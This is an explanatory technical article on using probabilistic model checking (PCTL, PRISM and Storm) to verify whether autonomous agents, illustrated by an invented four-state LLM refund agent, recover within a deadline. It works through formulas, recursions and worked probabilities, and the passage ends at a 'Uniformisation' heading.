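# Probabilistic model checking of whether autonomous agents recover within a deadline

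## What does it mean to verify that an agent recovers in time?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that picks its own actions over many steps, such as an inspection robot or a language model that calls software tools. Agents often recover after going wrong. For example, a robot may lose its position and find it again, or a program may repeat a failing call for a while and then try something else. The person responsible for the agent wants to know how likely it is to be working properly again within T steps of going wrong, and whether that is likely enough. Probabilistic model checking is a technique for answering this question by computing the probability for a mathematical model of the agent.

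Before a computer can check whether an agent recovers in time, someone has to define an undesirable state that the agent should leave, a recovered state that counts as acceptable, a deadline T, and a threshold p, the lowest acceptable probability of recovering by the deadline. General definitions of resilience don't specify most of these. NIST, the US standards institute, describes resilience in its AI Risk Management Framework as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", without a time limit or a probability. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter definition for groups of agents, which must return to optimal behaviour within a fixed time and then maintain it for a minimum period.

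### Model checking, with and without probabilities

In ordinary model checking, which doesn't use probabilities, an engineer describes a system as a set of states (the situations it can be in) and transitions (the moves it can make between them). The engineer also writes a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A program called a model checker then searches the model. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives three possible outcomes: the requirement holds, the requirement fails, or the checker runs out of computing resources. If the checker has no bugs, "holds" and "fails" are guaranteed to be correct for the model. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for helping to develop the method.

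Recovery can be a yes-or-no matter too. *Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) defines a system as resilient if, after enough further events have followed a fault, it again behaves as a fault-free system could. This is a strong guarantee, but an agent would fail the test whether its chance of getting stuck for good was one in a million or one in two. An operator who would accept the first risk but not the second needs to know the probability of recovery.

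A Markov chain supplies them. It is a set of states with a probability for each transition, and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so how long the agent has been in trouble makes no difference unless the modeller splits "in trouble" into several states to track this. Time here advances in discrete steps, and the modeller decides what a step represents, such as a second, a robot's movement or one tool call.

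Given a Markov chain and a requirement, a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the chain meets the requirement and compares it with the threshold. The tools can also report the probability itself, to a guaranteed precision, or an expected time (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). A typical query, from Hensel and colleagues, is whether the probability of reaching a target within 20 steps is at least 0.9. If the chain starts in the undesirable state and the target is the recovered state, this is a recovery requirement with T = 20 and p = 0.9.

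### An example with four states

The following agent is invented for illustration, and its numbers come from no real system. Suppose a language-model agent handles refund requests, and one step is one round of reasoning plus one tool call. It can be in four states:

- OK: the agent is working normally.
- DEGRADED: the agent is still running but making no useful progress, for instance because it keeps repeating a failed call.
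- HELP: the agent has stopped and is waiting for a person.
- LOST: the agent has done something it cannot undo, and the task is unrecoverable.

Each row of the table holds the probabilities of the next state, given the present one.

| From | to OK | to DEGRADED | to HELP | to LOST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OK | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| DEGRADED | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| HELP | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
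| LOST | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On average, the agent works for 50 steps (1/0.02) before it degrades, and a person takes two steps to rescue it from HELP. LOST is an absorbing state, which means the chain never leaves it.

Real models contain similar states. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses a Markov chain to model an inspection robot that switches to an emergency mode when it encounters critical radiation. The robot then halts and waits for somebody to retrieve it. That sounds like HELP, but the mode is absorbing in the model, so it behaves like LOST. Either modelling choice can be reasonable, but it determines whether a rescue can ever count as a recovery.

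PRISM, one of the two probabilistic model checkers that come up most often (Storm is the other), has a small language for writing such models down. In it, the table becomes:

```
dtmc

module agent
  // 0 = OK, 1 = DEGRADED, 2 = HELP, 3 = LOST
  s : [0..3] init 1;

  [] s=0 -> 0.98:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.60:(s'=0) + 0.25:(s'=1)
          + 0.10:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [] s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.5:(s'=2);
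  [] s=3 -> (s'=3);
endmodule

label "ok" = s=0;
label "lost" = s=3;
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain. The variable `s` holds the present state and `s'` the next one. In each command, the condition before the arrow specifies a state, and the part after the arrow lists the agent's possible next states and their probabilities. According to the PRISM manual, the tool reports an error if the probabilities in a command do not sum to one. This catches some typing errors, but not wrong probabilities that still sum to one. The labels name states so that a requirement can refer to them.

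The model starts in DEGRADED (`init 1`) because the recovery clock starts there. If it started in OK, the probability of reaching OK within T steps would be trivially 1, since the agent would already be there at step zero.

### All runs of a model, or some runs of the agent

With a deadline of two steps, we can list by hand every way the agent can get back to OK. It can recover at once (0.60), stay in DEGRADED for a step and then recover (0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15), or ask for help and get it immediately (0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05). The probability that it recovers in time is the sum, 0.80.

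A tester who didn't know the table might run this agent 100 times from DEGRADED. The expected number of recoveries within two steps is 80, but anything from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable. If the threshold were 0.75, a little under one in ten such batches would fall below it by chance. Testing samples some runs, whereas the calculation covers every run the model allows, weighted by its probability. PRISM does this calculation by "exhaustive search and numerical solution", as its manual puts it. Because the chain has infinitely many runs, PRISM works through the states and solves equations rather than listing the runs.

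Statistical model checking is a halfway method that simulates the model many times and attaches a statistical guarantee to the estimate. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, write that it does particularly well on Markov chains with a finite time horizon. Most recovery questions take this form. The method still samples runs of a model rather than runs of the agent.

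Exhaustive calculation soon takes a lot of computation because the number of states in a model grows quickly. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Their model has 90 states when there are two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, and around 22,500 states for the full game.

Testing has the large advantage of using the real agent. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tests embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. It measures recovery from the first step at which execution departs from its normal course to the first step at which it is acceptable again, and adds up the extra work in between. These measurements don't require assuming that the future depends only on the present state. But they cover only the disruptions and runs that the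 testers happened to try, so estimating a probability for new runs requires statistics or a model.

### When the agent has a choice

The four-state agent makes no decisions, so its next state from DEGRADED depends only on chance. Many agents can choose what to do in such a state, for example retry the failed call or restart from a saved point, and their chance of recovery depends on the choice. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds these choices to a Markov chain. In each state an action is selected, and that action determines the probabilities of the possible next states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a small grid that can head east or southeast from one square. If it heads east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

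A strategy, also called a policy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule that settles every choice in an MDP. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain because no choices remain. Volk and colleagues note that a Markov chain can also be viewed as an MDP with a single choice in each state.

When the model includes choices, each strategy has its own probability of recovering by the deadline. A team can check whether the requirement holds under every possible strategy, which means checking the worst one. This suits choices that the team does not control, such as an opponent's moves or the order in which computers on a network act. For the grid robot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues require that it reach its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8 under every strategy. If the team does control the choices, it can instead use the tool to find a strategy that meets the requirement, or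 to check only a strategy it already has. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses the Markov chain that a given strategy produces, with requirements such as reaching each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoiding a moving obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7.

### Where the method came from

In the 1980s researchers developed algorithms for computing the probability that a randomised program meets a specification in temporal logic. They mainly wanted to show that randomised algorithms were correct, which had turned out to be hard, especially when several processes run at once. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published a logic, now known as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), that can state a probability and a time limit in the same formula. One of their examples requires a request for service to have at least a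 98% chance of being met within 2 seconds. A recovery requirement has the same form, with a fault in place of the request and a return to normal in place of the service. Hansson and Jonsson also gave algorithms for checking a formula on a Markov chain, and the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the size of the chain and the formula.

In *PRISM*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2001) presented the tool of the same name while they were still building it at the University of Birmingham. The following year, Kwiatkowska and colleagues reported results for a model with up to 10 billion states of a consensus protocol, in which processes have to agree on a value. PRISM stored the model in a compressed form that relies on regularity, so irregular models don't benefit in the same way. Parker's (2002) thesis on the implementation includes sample requirements in the now familiar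 form, such as a probability of at least 0.98 that a network elects a leader within 5 rounds.

Storm is newer than PRISM. A group at RWTH Aachen University announced it in *A STORM is Coming* (2017), after five years of in-house development, and released it as open source the same year. It accepts PRISM's language as well as several others, so the refund agent above runs in either tool unchanged. Over the same decades, the applications have moved from distributed algorithms and communication protocols towards robots and other autonomous systems.

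### The agent, the model and the requirement

When a checker verifies that the agent recovers, the result is about a model of the agent, not the agent itself. The real refund agent can be in an enormous number of situations, which differ in the conversation so far, the tool responses and the state of the database. The model has only four states, and an abstraction maps each detailed situation to one of them. Somebody decided that a repeated failed call and a slow payment system both belong under DEGRADED, even though the agent may get out of one much faster than the other.

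Engineers may estimate the probabilities from experience or from traces, the recorded sequences of states and actions from individual runs. If the traces contained 1,000 visits to DEGRADED and the next state was OK in 600 of them, the estimate would be the 0.60 in the table. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) similarly fits Markov chains to traces of language-model agents to assess how likely the agent is to reach success before failure. According to the paper, its results are meaningful only if the choice of states and the tests of fit support treating the agent as a Markov chain.

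The requirement is also separate, and the people who will rely on the agent decide what it is. Suppose the refund team decides that handing over to a person is acceptable, so that HELP counts as a recovered state alongside OK. Then, with no change to the agent, the table or the PRISM module, the probability of recovering from DEGRADED within two steps rises from 0.80 to 0.875 (0.70 for recovering in the first step, plus 0.25 × 0.70 for recovering in the second).

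The checker determines only whether the model meets the requirement. Joost-Pieter Katoen, one of Storm's developers, writes in his RWTH Aachen lecture slides that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". This also applies to a failed check. The agent may really recover too slowly, but the model may also exaggerate some danger, or the team may have asked for more than it needs.

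## How is "recovers within the deadline" written as a formula?

Suppose the refund team wants the agent, once degraded, to be working normally again within 4 steps with a probability of at least 0.9. In PCTL, this becomes:

```
P≥0.9 [ F≤4 ok ]
```

"Recovers within the deadline" doesn't specify which incidents count, when the clock starts, or whether a brief return to normal is enough. Different answers give different formulas, and the refund agent satisfies some and violates others.

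### The operators

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a single state, such as DEGRADED. A path formula is true or false of a path, meaning an infinite sequence of states that the chain could go through, such as DEGRADED, DEGRADED, OK, OK and so on. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the grammar without time limits. With the time-limited version of "until" added, it is:

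```
state formulas   φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p [ ψ ]
path formulas    ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ
```

Here `a` is a label such as ok, ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a probability, and k is a number of steps. The path operators mean the following:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds one step from now.
- φ1 U φ2 ("until"): φ2 holds at some point, and φ1 holds in every state before that point.
- φ1 U≤k φ2 ("bounded until"): the same, but φ2 must hold by step k. The present state is step 0.

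The operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, and F≤k φ stands for true U≤k φ. G φ means that φ holds at every step, so it is true exactly when F ¬φ is false. The grammar doesn't allow path formulas to be negated, but changing the probability bound has the same effect, so P≥0.9 [ G φ ] is another way of writing P≤0.1 [ F ¬φ ].

The P operator turns a path formula into a state formula. A state satisfies P≥p [ ψ ] if the paths that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. Requiring p = 1 is slightly weaker than requiring ψ to hold on every path. For example, P≥1 [ F ok ] is true in HELP even though one path stays in HELP forever, because that path has probability 0.

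The innermost part of the team's formula, the label ok, is a state formula that is true only in OK. F≤4 ok is a path formula, true of any path that visits OK at step 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The full formula, P≥0.9 [ F≤4 ok ], is a state formula, and it is true in DEGRADED, where the probability of such a path is 0.906. The formula doesn't mention DEGRADED, so whoever runs the check has to specify the starting state separately, which is easy to get wrong.

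### Typing the formula into a model checker

In PRISM's plain-text syntax the requirement is `P>=0.9 [ F<=4 "ok" ]`, and the answer is true or false. Replacing the threshold with `=?` gives the probability instead. The deadline can also be a constant whose value the user supplies later:

```
const int T;
P=? [ F<=T "ok" ]
```

PRISM can evaluate this query for a range of values of T and plot the results. For the refund agent, the shortest deadline that meets the requirement is T = 4, since T = 3 gives only 0.875. For an MDP, the user writes `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`, and PRISM checks a requirement such as `P>=0.9` against the minimum probability over all strategies.

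The bound `F=4` looks like `F<=4` but refers to the state at exactly step 4. From DEGRADED, `P=? [ F=4 "ok" ]` is 0.880, which is below the team's threshold. This probability is lower than the one for `F<=4` because it excludes runs in which the agent recovered early but had degraded again by step 4. A dashboard that samples the agent's status once, at the deadline, estimates this lower probability.

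By default, PRISM reports the value for the model's initial state only, although it usually computes the values for all states. A filter selects other states:

```
filter(state,  P=? [ F<=4 "ok" ], s=1)
filter(forall, P>=0.9 [ F<=4 "ok" ], s=1)
filter(printall, P=? [ F<=4 "ok" ])
```

The `state` filter returns the value for the one state that matches `s=1`, which is DEGRADED, and gives an error if several states match. The `forall` filter returns true if the formula holds in every matching state. The `printall` filter lists the values for all the states:

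| Starting state | Probability of being in OK at some point within 4 steps |
| --- | --- |
| OK | 1 |
| DEGRADED | 0.906 |
| HELP | 0.938 |
| LOST | 0 |

There is also a plain `print` filter, but it leaves out states whose value is zero. Here it would omit LOST, the state the team most needs to know about.

### Which incidents count?

The model in the running example starts in DEGRADED, so the default check happens to be the right one. Changing `init 1` to `init 0` would make the model start in OK. The requirement would then be trivially true, even for an agent that never recovers, because the agent is in OK at step 0.

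Adding the condition "if degraded" to the front of the formula doesn't help. With a label for DEGRADED, the formula would be `"degraded" => P>=0.9 [ F<=4 "ok" ]`. In OK the condition is false, so the formula is true whether or not the agent meets the recovery requirement. According to its manual, PRISM used to check such formulas from all states and now checks them only from the initial state. A team that reuses an old properties file could therefore get a pass even if the agent fails the requirement. Wrapping the formula in a `forall` filter makes PRISM check all states again.

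A cautious engineer might go further and demand timely recovery from every state other than OK:

```
filter(forall, P>=0.9 [ F<=4 "ok" ], !"ok")
```

This fails because the probability of recovery from LOST is 0, and no improvement to DEGRADED or HELP could change that. Treating LOST as a state the agent should leave again contradicts the model. Excluding LOST from the starting states (`!"ok" & !"lost"`) makes the check pass without hiding losses, because runs that go from DEGRADED to LOST still count as failures in the 0.906. The team may still want a separate limit on losses, such as `P<=0.05 [ F "lost" ]` from DEGRADED. The agent would fail it, since 1 incident in 15 (0.067) ends in LOST.

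The original formula, checked only from the DEGRADED state, covers one incident, and the agent passes with a probability of 0.906. That probability doesn't depend on how often incidents happen, so it would be the same if the agent degraded every other step instead of every fiftieth.

An operator who reads "the agent recovers within 4 steps with probability 0.9" may have something stronger in mind, namely that with probability 0.9 the agent recovers in time from every incident in its working life. As a formula, this is:

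```
P≥0.9 [ G (degraded ⇒ F≤4 ok) ]
```

The P now applies to the agent's whole history. The agent recovers in time from each incident with probability 0.906, independently of the others, so it recovers in time from ten in a row with probability 0.906^10, or about 0.37. Over an unlimited run the probability is 0, because the agent keeps having new incidents until it misses a deadline. A longer deadline would not make the requirement achievable. Even with no deadline, the agent would recover from ten incidents in a row only about half the time, since each has a 1 in 15 chance of ending in LOST.

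This formula lies outside PCTL, whose grammar requires a P directly around each temporal operator. It belongs to PCTL\*, a larger logic that lets temporal operators be combined freely inside one P. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) has an example of the same form, "99% of the executions answer each request eventually". PRISM supports PCTL\*, but the combined formulas in its manual have no time limits on the inner operators. A user can avoid the question by spelling out the four steps with X:

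```
P=? [ G ("degraded" =>
      (X ("ok" | (X ("ok" | (X ("ok" | (X "ok")))))))) ]
```

Over a short period, the same form has the opposite weakness and can accept an agent that never recovers. Suppose an agent starts in OK, degrades with probability 0.02 per step as before, and cannot recover. Its chance of getting through the first five steps without degrading is 0.98^5, or 0.904, so it satisfies P≥0.9 [ G≤5 (degraded ⇒ F≤4 ok) ].

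Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, warn of this effect, which they call vacuous satisfaction. If the triggering condition is rare, a requirement with the probability at the very front can hold with high probability even though the response always fails. They prefer to put the probability after the condition, as in "If A, then with probability ≥ 0.9 eventually B". For the refund agent this gives:

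```
P≥1 [ G (degraded ⇒ P≥0.9 [ F≤4 ok ]) ]
```

In words, whenever the agent is in DEGRADED, its chance of being back in OK within 4 steps is at least 0.9. This is a valid PCTL formula, and the agent satisfies it from any starting state. The agent that never recovers violates it. This is probably the formula most teams mean by "recovers within the deadline", though someone who runs the agent for a month should also work out how many late recoveries to expect. Since the agent has a 0.906 chance of recovering in time from each incident, a little under one in ten recoveries should be late.

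### Published patterns

Engineers can use a catalogue of patterns instead of settling such questions from scratch for each requirement. Grunske (2008), in *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties*, collected 152 properties from academic examples and 48 from elsewhere, and used them to build ProProST, a catalogue of eight patterns with a structured English grammar for filling them in. Its probabilistic response pattern, in which one event must follow another with a given probability, suits a recovery requirement, with the fault as the trigger and the return to normal as the response. *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) later combined patterns with and without probabilities and time limits in one catalogue.

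Mavridou and colleagues take a different route. They extend FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, so that an engineer can type a restricted form of English and receive a formula in PRISM's syntax. In that language the team could write:

```
upon degraded the agent shall with probability >= 0.9
within 4 ticks satisfy ok
```

They tried the language on 334 requirements from the research literature, public repositories and an industrial case study about autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. To check the translation, they generated random models, worked out the expected answers separately, and compared them with PRISM's. This helps catch incorrect formulas, but not mistakes in the sentence the engineer writes. For instance, if the engineer leaves out "within 4 ticks", the tool assumes "eventually", and the refund agent would pass with probability 0.933 (14/15) without having to meet a deadline.

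### What may happen on the way back

F≤4 ok accepts any route back to OK, including one through HELP, where a person has to rescue the agent. If the team wants the agent to recover unaided, it can replace "eventually" with "until":

```
P=? [ s!=2 U<=4 "ok" ]
```

Here `s!=2` excludes HELP. The probability from DEGRADED falls from 0.906 to 0.797, so human help accounts for about 11 percentage points of the probability of timely recovery. Without help, the probability would reach only 0.80 even with no deadline. The same construction can forbid anything else the team considers worse than being stuck, such as a robot entering a restricted area while it tries to find its position, if the model has a state for it. Engineers have long used this construction without probabilities. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, a companion to an older catalogue of temporal-logic patterns, includes a constrained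 response pattern that bars a chosen event between the trigger and the response.

### Staying recovered

An agent that reaches OK at step 4 satisfies F≤4 ok even if it degrades again at step 5. Whether that should count as a recovery depends on the use, but several recent definitions of resilience exclude it.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, split resilience into recoverability, which is returning to normal within a time α, and durability, which is then staying normal for a time β. Their motivating case is a self-driving car that occasionally leaves its lane. A rule that the car must never leave the lane is unrealistic, and a rule that it must eventually return would allow it to weave in and out. They write, for a desired condition φ:

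```
¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ
```

The system violates φ until some time no later than α, and φ then holds continuously for at least β. This is a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes a single recorded signal and has no probabilities. Putting the formula inside a P operator gives the probability that a run of the model recovers by α and then satisfies φ for at least β.

For the refund agent, let α be 4 and β be 10, so that the agent must be in OK for ten consecutive steps, counting the one at which it arrives. It arrives in time with probability 0.906 and then avoids degrading nine times with probability 0.98^9, or 0.834. The product is 0.756, well below a threshold of 0.9. Because 0.906 is barely above that threshold, the agent would fail even if the team required only one further step in OK (0.888).

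A tempting way to stay within PCTL is to give each half its own threshold:

```
P>=0.9 [ F<=4 P>=0.8 [ G<=9 "ok" ] ]
```

The agent passes this check because the inner formula is true in OK, where 0.834 is more than 0.8, and the agent reaches OK in time with probability 0.906. But only about 76% of incidents lead to a timely recovery that lasts. To get a guarantee about the two together, the team needs a single P around both.

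Chen and colleagues also distinguish their formula from F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, which they call stability. Stability accepts any lasting recovery that begins by the deadline, whereas their formula requires the first recovery to last. An agent that recovers at step 1, relapses at step 2 and recovers for good at step 3 is stable but not resilient in their sense. The refund agent is stable with probability 0.771 and resilient with probability 0.756. The gap is small because relapses are rare, but it would be larger for an agent that often switches between working and not working. An engineer can easily check stability by accident, because the obvious way to model durability is to count consecutive steps in OK and require the count to reach ten by step 13, which accepts later recoveries as well as the first.

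Chen and colleagues give each run two numbers as well as a yes or no. The first is how early the run recovered relative to α, and the second is how much longer than β it then held. A refund agent that recovers at step 1 and stays in OK for 15 steps would score (3, 5). They don't combine the two numbers, so a run with (2, 5) is neither better nor worse than one with (3, 3). *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) looks for controllers that do well on both, and criticises the earlier time robustness measure because it captures only the speed of recovery.

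Fast recovery and durable recovery may conflict. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, which uses the same formula for groups of agents, points out that agents which revise their beliefs on little evidence recover quickly but are more likely to be wrong and have to revise again. Waiting for better evidence makes recovery slower but more durable. If so, a formula with a tight deadline and no durability condition favors hasty recoveries.

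### Onset or detection

The deadline may run from the moment the agent goes wrong or from the moment a person or monitor notices. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* uses both starting points. It sets one limit on the time from a change in the environment until all the agents know about it, and another on the time from then until they are all acting optimally again. Full recovery may therefore take as long as the two limits combined.

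Whether the clock starts at onset or at detection can decide the result. Suppose the refund agent doesn't try to recover until a monitor flags the problem, two steps after onset. If the clock starts at detection, the agent has 4 steps and recovers in time with probability 0.906. If it starts at onset, only 2 steps remain, the probability is 0.80, and the requirement fails. With the clock starting at detection, the monitor could take 100 steps and the check would still pass. That may be reasonable when separate teams are responsible for the agent and the monitor, but a customer's wait for a refund includes the time before detection.

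To check the onset version, the modeller needs to add a separate state for "degraded but not yet noticed" and start the clock there. How long real monitors take to notice degradation has to be measured.

A similar choice arises within an incident. In the language of Mavridou and colleagues, "upon degraded" triggers the requirement when the agent enters the degraded condition, and "whenever degraded" triggers it at every step while the condition lasts. The two are equivalent for the four-state chain because DEGRADED is a single state. If the modeller splits it into "recently degraded" and "degraded for a long time", and recovery from the latter is slower, "whenever" requires a probability of 0.9 from both states, while "upon" requires it only from "recently degraded", where incidents begin.

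### Why not use the mean recovery time?

Mean time to recovery is a familiar figure in operations, and PRISM can compute it. The modeller attaches a reward of 1 to every step, here called "steps", and asks for the expected total before the agent reaches OK:

```
R{"steps"}=? [ F "ok" ]
```

The mean time to reach the target is 2 from HELP and infinite from DEGRADED. Kwiatkowska and Parker define the accumulated reward as infinite on any path that never reaches the target, and 1 incident in 15 ends in LOST. A positive probability of an infinite time makes the mean infinite, however quickly the other 14 incidents end. An agent that ended in LOST once in a million incidents would have the same mean, so we cannot use the mean to distinguish a poor agent from an excellent one.

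People often average only over the incidents that ended. For the refund agent this gives about 1.6 steps, which sounds very good but leaves out the incidents that went worst. Making DEGRADED more likely to lead to LOST could even lower the average, if most of the lost incidents would otherwise have been slow to recover.

Even when every incident ends, the mean recovery time doesn't determine whether an agent meets a deadline. Suppose one agent always takes 5 steps to recover, and another takes 1 step in 90% of incidents and 41 steps in the rest. Both have a mean of 5, but the probability of recovering within 4 steps is 0 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second. A very low mean does guarantee frequent recovery within the deadline. If recovery takes at least one step and the mean is at most 1.4, Markov's inequality implies that at least 90% of incidents end within 4 steps. This condition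 is much stricter than necessary, since the second agent also reaches 90% with a mean of 5.

A team that wants to report a single time can use a percentile instead. For the refund agent, the shortest deadline that it meets with probability 0.9 is 4 steps. No deadline gives a probability of 0.95, because the agent only ever recovers from 93.3% of incidents.

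## How does the model checker compute the probability?

To check a requirement with a deadline, the model checker starts at the deadline, where the probability is obvious, and works backwards one step at a time. For a small model, the calculation is short enough to do on paper.

### Working backwards from the deadline

Let D(k) be the probability that the refund agent reaches OK within k steps from DEGRADED, and H(k) the same probability from HELP. With no steps left, an agent that isn't yet in OK is too late, so D(0) and H(0) are both 0. With k steps left, the agent takes one step and then has k−1 steps left from wherever it lands:

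```
D(k) = 0.6 + 0.25 D(k−1) + 0.1 H(k−1)
H(k) = 0.5 + 0.5 H(k−1)
```

The 0.6 and the 0.5 are the probabilities of moving straight to OK, where the agent has recovered. The 0.05 probability of moving to LOST adds nothing to the probability of recovery, because the agent cannot reach OK from LOST.

| Steps left (k) | D(k) | H(k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
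| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.969 |

For example, D(4) is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.875, or 0.906, the first value above the threshold of 0.9. Extending the deadline further raises D by smaller and smaller amounts. In the limit, H is 1 and D stops changing, so D = 0.6 + 0.25 D + 0.1. Solving this gives D = 14/15, or 0.933, the upper limit for any deadline.

The same recursion works for any bounded until, φ1 U≤k φ2. The value of a state s with k steps left is:

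- 1 if φ2 is true in s;
- 0 if φ2 is false in s and either φ1 is false too or k = 0;
- otherwise, the average of the next states' values with k−1 steps left, weighted by the transition probabilities.

The formula `s!=2 U<=4 "ok"` requires recovery without human help, so the checker fixes the value of HELP at 0. The value of D is then 0.600, 0.750, 0.788 and 0.797 over the four iterations.

If one P operator contains another, the checker evaluates the inner one first, as Kwiatkowska and Parker describe. It finds the states that satisfy the inner formula, treats them as if they had their own label, and then evaluates the outer formula.

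Each backward step multiplies the transition matrix by a column of values, one per state. A deadline of T steps requires T such multiplications, and this single pass gives the probability of recovery for every starting state and every deadline up to T.

### Retry or escalate

Now suppose the agent has a choice in DEGRADED. It can retry, with the same probabilities as before, or escalate, which takes one step and leads straight to HELP. In PRISM the model type changes from `dtmc` to `mdp`, and DEGRADED gets two commands instead of one:

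```
[retry]    s=1 -> 0.60:(s'=0) + 0.25:(s'=1)
                + 0.10:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=3);
[escalate] s=1 -> (s'=2);
```

The recursion needs only one change. At each step the checker works out the value of both actions and keeps the larger one to find the best strategy, or the smaller one to find the worst. For the best strategy this gives:

```
D(k) = max( 0.6 + 0.25 D(k−1) + 0.1 H(k−1),  H(k−1) )
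```

In the following table, the "retry" column gives the value of retrying and then choosing as well as possible afterwards. The best strategy's value in each row is the larger of the "retry" and "escalate" values.

| Steps left | Retry now | Escalate now | Worst strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
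| 5 | 0.920 | 0.9375 | 0.9125 |
| 6 | 0.931 | 0.969 | 0.925 |

At T = 4, `Pmax=?` gives 0.906 and `Pmin=?` gives 0.875. PRISM checks the requirement `P>=0.9 [ F<=4 "ok" ]` against the minimum, so the requirement is false, even though an agent that always retries would meet it. If the team controls the choice, it can instead search for a strategy that meets the requirement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this strategy synthesis.

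At T = 5 even the worst strategy passes, with a probability of 0.9125. One strategy with this minimum probability is to retry once and then escalate if the agent is still in DEGRADED. It does worse than always retrying (0.920) or escalating at once (0.9375) because the retry risks moving the agent to LOST and leaves the person less time before the deadline. Comparing only those two simpler strategies would miss the minimum.

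The table also shows that the best action depends on the time left. With four steps or fewer the agent should retry, and with five or more it should escalate (0.9375 against 0.920). Escalating is slow but never ends in LOST, so it's better once there is enough time for the person to respond. With no deadline, the agent should always escalate, and it would recover with probability 1.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a memoryless strategy, which uses only the present state, is enough for queries without a deadline, such as the probability of ever reaching a target. With a deadline, the strategy may also need the time remaining. For step-bounded properties, PRISM therefore generates a finite-memory strategy, which updates an extra memory value during the run. An engineer who builds the agent has to give it the same information. Suppose the deadline is 6 steps after the problem starts, and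 a monitor takes either one or two steps to detect the problem. The agent should escalate if five steps remain and retry if four remain. It needs the time remaining to choose between these actions, because its state is DEGRADED in both cases.

### When one step takes a second and another takes an hour

So far every step has counted the same. For the refund agent, a step in DEGRADED is a round of reasoning and a tool call, which may take a few seconds, while a step in HELP is a wait for a person. A requirement of "4 steps" adds these together, so it doesn't measure how long the customer waits.

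One remedy is to make every step equally long, for example six seconds, and change the probabilities to match. If a person takes an hour on average to make a rescue, the chance of a rescue in any one step falls from 0.5 to 1/600. The recursion still works, but a 90-minute deadline now takes 900 steps.

The other remedy is a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), which has a rate for each transition instead of a probability. If a state has only one outgoing transition, with rate λ, that transition happens within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt) and takes 1/λ on average. If a state has several outgoing transitions, the one that happens first determines the next state.

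Suppose each round in DEGRADED takes six seconds on average, or ten rounds a minute, and a person takes an hour. The rates per minute are then:

- DEGRADED to OK: 6
- DEGRADED to HELP: 1
- DEGRADED to LOST: 0.5
- HELP to OK: 1/60

The 0.25 chance of staying in DEGRADED reduces the rate at which the agent leaves that state from 10 to 7.5 per minute. It has no separate rate because staying doesn't change the agent's state.

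This model has the same chance of eventual recovery as the original chain, 0.933, but the timing is very different. The probability of being back in OK is 0.810 after five minutes and 0.884 after an hour, and reaches 0.9 after about 83 minutes. In the original chain it passes 0.9 at the fourth step, partly because a person's help arrives after two steps on average. The advice on escalation also changes. If handing over takes no time, more than about two and a half hours must remain for escalating at once to be better than retrying.

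Requirements for CTMCs have their own logic, continuous stochastic logic (CSL), which replaces the step bound with an interval of real time. With time in minutes, the refund agent satisfies `P>=0.9 [ F<=90 "ok" ]` but not the same formula with 80. In their lecture slides on CTMCs, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a recovery requirement as an example:

```
down → P>0.75 [ ¬fail U[1,2] up ]
```

CSL can express the requirement that, after a shutdown, the system has a probability above 0.75 of completing its recovery between one and two hours later without failing again first. Its S operator can also express a requirement on the share of time the system spends working in the long run. An agent that recovers quickly but degrades constantly could satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

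#### Uniformisation

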